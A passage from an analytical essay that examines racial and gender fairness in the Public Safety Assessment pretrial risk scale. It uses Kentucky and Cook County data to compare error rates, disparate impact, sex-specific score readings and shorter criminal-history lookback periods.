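Equal meaning at every score guarantees equal PPV only if the two groups also have the same mix of scores above the cut-off, though Chouldechova treats it as a guarantee without that condition. If one group's high-risk members mostly score 5 and the other's mostly score 6, their PPVs will differ even though each score means the same for both groups. This makes little difference in Kentucky.

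### Error rates in Kentucky

In the next table, a score of 5 or 6 counts as high risk for missed court dates and new arrests, and the flag counts as high risk for violence. The figures are calculated from the published counts, and those for Black defendants come first.

| Outcome | Labelled high risk | Failed, among those labelled high risk | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
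| Missed court | 20%, 14% | 27%, 28% | 18%, 12% | 68%, 73% |
| New arrest | 16%, 10% | 21%, 22% | 14%, 9% | 69%, 80% |
| New violent arrest | 10%, 6% | 3.6%, 2.8% | 9%, 6% | 81%, 83% |

The false negative rates are high because few defendants score 5 or 6, so most failures come from people with lower scores.

For missed court dates, a high score means almost the same risk for Black and white defendants. Among people who came to every hearing, Black defendants were about one and a half times as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. The difference in base rates explains only about half of this gap, in relative terms. The odds of missing court, *p* / (1 − *p*), were 1.23 times as high for Black defendants. Among people who missed court, Black defendants were also 1.18 times as likely to have had a high score, because more Black defendants had high scores overall.

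Suppose a court orders ten check-ins for everyone with a 5 or 6 and none for anyone else. Among defendants who would have attended every hearing anyway, Black defendants get an average of 1.8 check-ins and white defendants get 1.2. Chouldechova measures disparate impact as this difference, which equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by dropping the check-ins for about 1,800 of the roughly 4,300 Black defendants with a score of 5. It would then supervise every white defendant with a 5 but only 58 percent of Black defendants with the same score, although both groups miss court about 26 percent of the time. The false negative rate for Black defendants, which is currently lower than the 73 percent rate for white defendants, would rise to 78 percent.

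For new arrests, by contrast, Black and white defendants had nearly equal base rates, so Chouldechova's equation can't explain why the false positive rate was 14 percent for Black defendants and 9 percent for white defendants. The gap comes from Black defendants' higher scores. The regression test found an error in the same direction, so both standards suggest that the scale scores Black defendants somewhat too high for this outcome.

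For violence, the fairness standards conflict. The scores understate Black defendants' rate of violent arrest relative to white defendants', so correcting the scores would mean flagging more Black defendants. But among people with no violent arrest, 9 percent of Black defendants and 6 percent of white defendants were already flagged.

Men and women missed court at the same rate in Kentucky, so both standards could hold, and both did. The false positive rate at scores of 5 and 6 was about 13 percent for each group, and the false negative rate was 73 percent for men and 71 percent for women.

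### Whether the scale has a disparate impact

Researchers can measure disparate impact from scores and decisions alone, even for people whose outcomes were not observed, because, unlike error rates, it does not depend on who failed. Lawson et al. (2024) insist that evaluations keep disparate impact separate from predictive bias.

DeMichele and colleagues (2020) claim that the racial differences in the FTA scores "do not lead to disparate impact." This is defensible on a narrow reading, since those differences mostly make low-scoring Black defendants look less likely to miss court than they are. But the scale as a whole can still have a disparate impact. Black defendants had low FTA scores less often than white defendants (35 versus 45 percent) and high scores more often, so a court that attaches stricter conditions to higher scores will impose them on a larger share of Black defendants.

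Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky's 2011 risk assessment law had no effect on racial disparities in detention better supports the article's position. But she compares decisions before and after the law, and judges may have treated racial groups unequally in both periods.

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, tested disparate impact directly, using the released defendants from the Kentucky study and public data from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The Cook County data cover 48,318 people booked from July 2016 to December 2018, 83 percent of them Black. She grouped the new-arrest scores into low (1 and 2), medium (3 and 4) and high (5 and 6).

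She used the four-fifths rule from employment law as her benchmark. Under this rule of thumb, a hiring practice is suspect if one group's rate of favourable results is less than 80 percent of the other group's.

| Share with a low new-arrest score | Black | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, released | 33.4% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Cook County, released | 29.9% | 48.4% | 62% |
| Cook County, everyone scored | 24.6% | 42.1% | 58% |

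All three ratios fall below 80 percent. The last row includes people who stayed in jail, so judges' release decisions can't have created the gap.

Hamilton's test of the high-risk group is weaker. She divided the white share with high scores by the Black share and got 61 percent in Kentucky, also below the threshold. But the favourable result is avoiding a high score, which 83.8 percent of Black defendants and 90.1 percent of white defendants did. That ratio is 93 percent, which passes. The same scores can pass or fail the rule depending on which result counts as the benefit, so a county that adopts the rule has to decide that in advance.

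Her regressions found predictive bias in both places, in opposite directions.

| Share with a new arrest | Kentucky, Black | Kentucky, white | Cook County, Black | Cook County, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Medium | 11.9% | 13.0% | 21.5% | 16.1% |
| High | 21.0% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 23.5% |

The new-arrest scale overstates Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants' in the Kentucky data, but understates it in Cook County, most of all at low scores. A correction based on the Kentucky data would have made the error in Cook County worse.

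Hamilton also found that the scale ranked Black defendants less accurately than white defendants in Cook County (AUCs of 0.56 and 0.61) but about equally well in Kentucky (0.64 and 0.63). These AUCs are lower than they would be with all six scores, because combining the scores into three groups produces more ties. Her article marks the difference between 25.8 and 23.5 percent as not significant in one table and significant in another. The difference is not significant, because the high group has only about 600 white defendants.

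She concludes that a low or medium rating deserves a fair degree of confidence, because at least 80 percent of the people with those ratings had no new arrest. Among Black defendants in Cook County, 81.0 percent of those rated low or medium had no new arrest, less than one percentage point above the 80.1 percent for all released Black defendants.

### The case for and against comparing error rates

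Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ between groups even when the scale treats equally risky people identically. In the earlier example of unequal AUCs, groups 1 and 2 failed at the same rate at each score, but 200 of the 1,000 people in group 1 had high scores, compared with 100 in group 2. If "high" is the cut-off, the false positive rate is 16 percent in group 1 (130 of 820) and 8 percent in group 2 (65 of 795), even though more people in group 2 fail overall.

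An error rate can also improve without anyone getting better treatment. Suppose police start arresting another 1,000 people from group 1 for trivial offences, all of whom get low scores, and 900 of them don't fail. The same 130 people are wrongly labelled high-risk, but the false positive rate falls from 16 to 8 percent. A county could appear fairer by arresting more people who pose little risk.

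Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object that it takes each group's recorded risk as given. Bernard Harcourt's objection to criminal records applies here. If police have watched one group more closely, its scores and its later arrests will both overstate its offending, yet a given score can still correspond to the same arrest rate in both groups. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, under the heading "the impossibility of race neutrality", Mayson argues that predictions drawn from an unequal past carry the inequality forward.

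This objection is stronger than the comparison of error rates, and it applies to those rates too, because they also depend on recorded failures. If police miss more reoffending in one group, some of that group's apparent false positives are people who reoffended without being arrested. Balancing the published error rates wouldn't correct this.

Abandoning the scale does not avoid the conflict either. Chouldechova's equation holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's intuition. Suppose Black and white defendants fail at different overall rates, but those the judge considers high-risk fail equally often. The judge's error rates will then differ by race. With a judge, though, nobody can calculate those rates unless the judge records a prediction.

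The consequences of a high score matter more than any of these statistics. If a high score leads to a text reminder, an unequal false positive rate means that some people get messages they didn't need. If it leads to jail, the same rate means that more people in one group are held although they would have returned to court. Requiring a score to mean the same thing for every group is still a reasonable minimum, but meeting it doesn't justify every use of the score. DeMichele and Baumgartner describe the lack of agreed standards for judging bias as the crux of the debate.

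### Reading women's scores differently

When the same score means different things for two groups, a court can interpret it differently for each. Skeem and colleagues proposed this for women on the federal PCRA, and Kentucky's violence scores illustrate how it would work.

| Violence score | Women with a violent arrest | Men with a violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
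| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 4.0% |

For scores from 2 to 5, women's rates are close to those of men who scored one point lower. The violence flag begins at 5 on this scale, so it applies to the roughly 1,500 women who scored 5, whose rate was 2.4 percent, but not to the roughly 15,000 men who scored 4, whose rate was 2.3 percent. Lowering women's scores by one point would remove the flag from those women.

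DeMichele and colleagues' objection to informal adjustments is a good argument against leaving them to each judge, but a much weaker one against a published conversion table, which staff would apply as mechanically as they now convert points to scores.

Their other objection, that adjustments for race might follow, is harder to answer. In Kentucky, Black defendants with a violence score of 2 had the same rate of violent arrest as white defendants with a score of 3 (1.1 percent). The reasoning that lowers women's scores would therefore raise Black defendants' scores, and a court would be labelling people more dangerous because of their race. American constitutional law demands a stronger justification for classifying people by race than by sex, so a court could accept the adjustment for sex and refuse the one for race, but not on grounds of accuracy.

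The adjustment would also widen the gap in error rates. Among people with no violent arrest, about 8 percent of men and 4 percent of women were flagged. The one-point shift would lower the rate for women to below 1 percent. The shift is also based on little data, because few flagged women had a violent arrest.

Developers can instead take gender into account when they build the scale. *Advancing pretrial assessments* describes the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen, a tool built with "gender-responsive modeling" from the records of 28,147 defendants. The paper reports that the tool predicts about equally well across gender and racial groups. Unlike the PSA, the tool uses information that can change over time, so it takes more work to score.

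### Counting fewer years of criminal history

Another remedy applies the same scoring rule to everyone but ignores old convictions. The PSA's new-arrest scale counts convictions and sentences from a person's whole adult life. In *How long is long enough*, DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues (2024) rescored jail admissions from a large jurisdiction in the southeastern United States, counting only criminal history from the most recent one to ten years. Shorter periods put fewer people in the high-risk group without reducing predictive validity. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which dates the study to 2023, reports that the share of Black people with high scores fell.

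A 45-year-old whose only record is a robbery conviction and a prison sentence at 25 gets 1 point for the felony, 1 for the violent conviction and 2 for the sentence. These 4 points give him a new-arrest score of 3. If staff count only the past ten years, he gets no points and a score of 1. Counting only those years can affect only the points for convictions and sentences, which are at most 6 of the 13.

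This is a more practical remedy than separate readings by group. It applies the same rule to everyone, uses records that staff already search, and removes the convictions furthest from a person's present conduct. It would do less about unequal enforcement today, because recent convictions reflect recent policing.

The result needs more support before a court relies on it. Predictive validity is usually measured by the AUC, which can stay the same while the failure rate at each score changes. People with old convictions would move to low scores, and if they are arrested more often than others with those scores, the arrest rate at those scores would rise. Suppose the arrest rate is 4 percent for people with no record and 8 percent for people with only old convictions. If people with only old convictions make up 5 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants with a score of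 1, the arrest rate at that score would be 4.2 percent for white defendants and 4.8 percent for Black defendants. The change would then reduce a disparity in scores but introduce a small difference between the groups in the risk a score represents, which a court might reasonably accept.

Fewer high scores also mean fewer false positives and more false negatives at the same cut-off. A court could get a similar reduction in false positives by raising the cut-off, so shorter histories should be compared with a higher cut-off that labels the same number of people high risk. The study covers only one jurisdiction. Courts elsewhere may have more or fewer defendants with long gaps in their records, and the effect on Black and white defendants would vary with that number.
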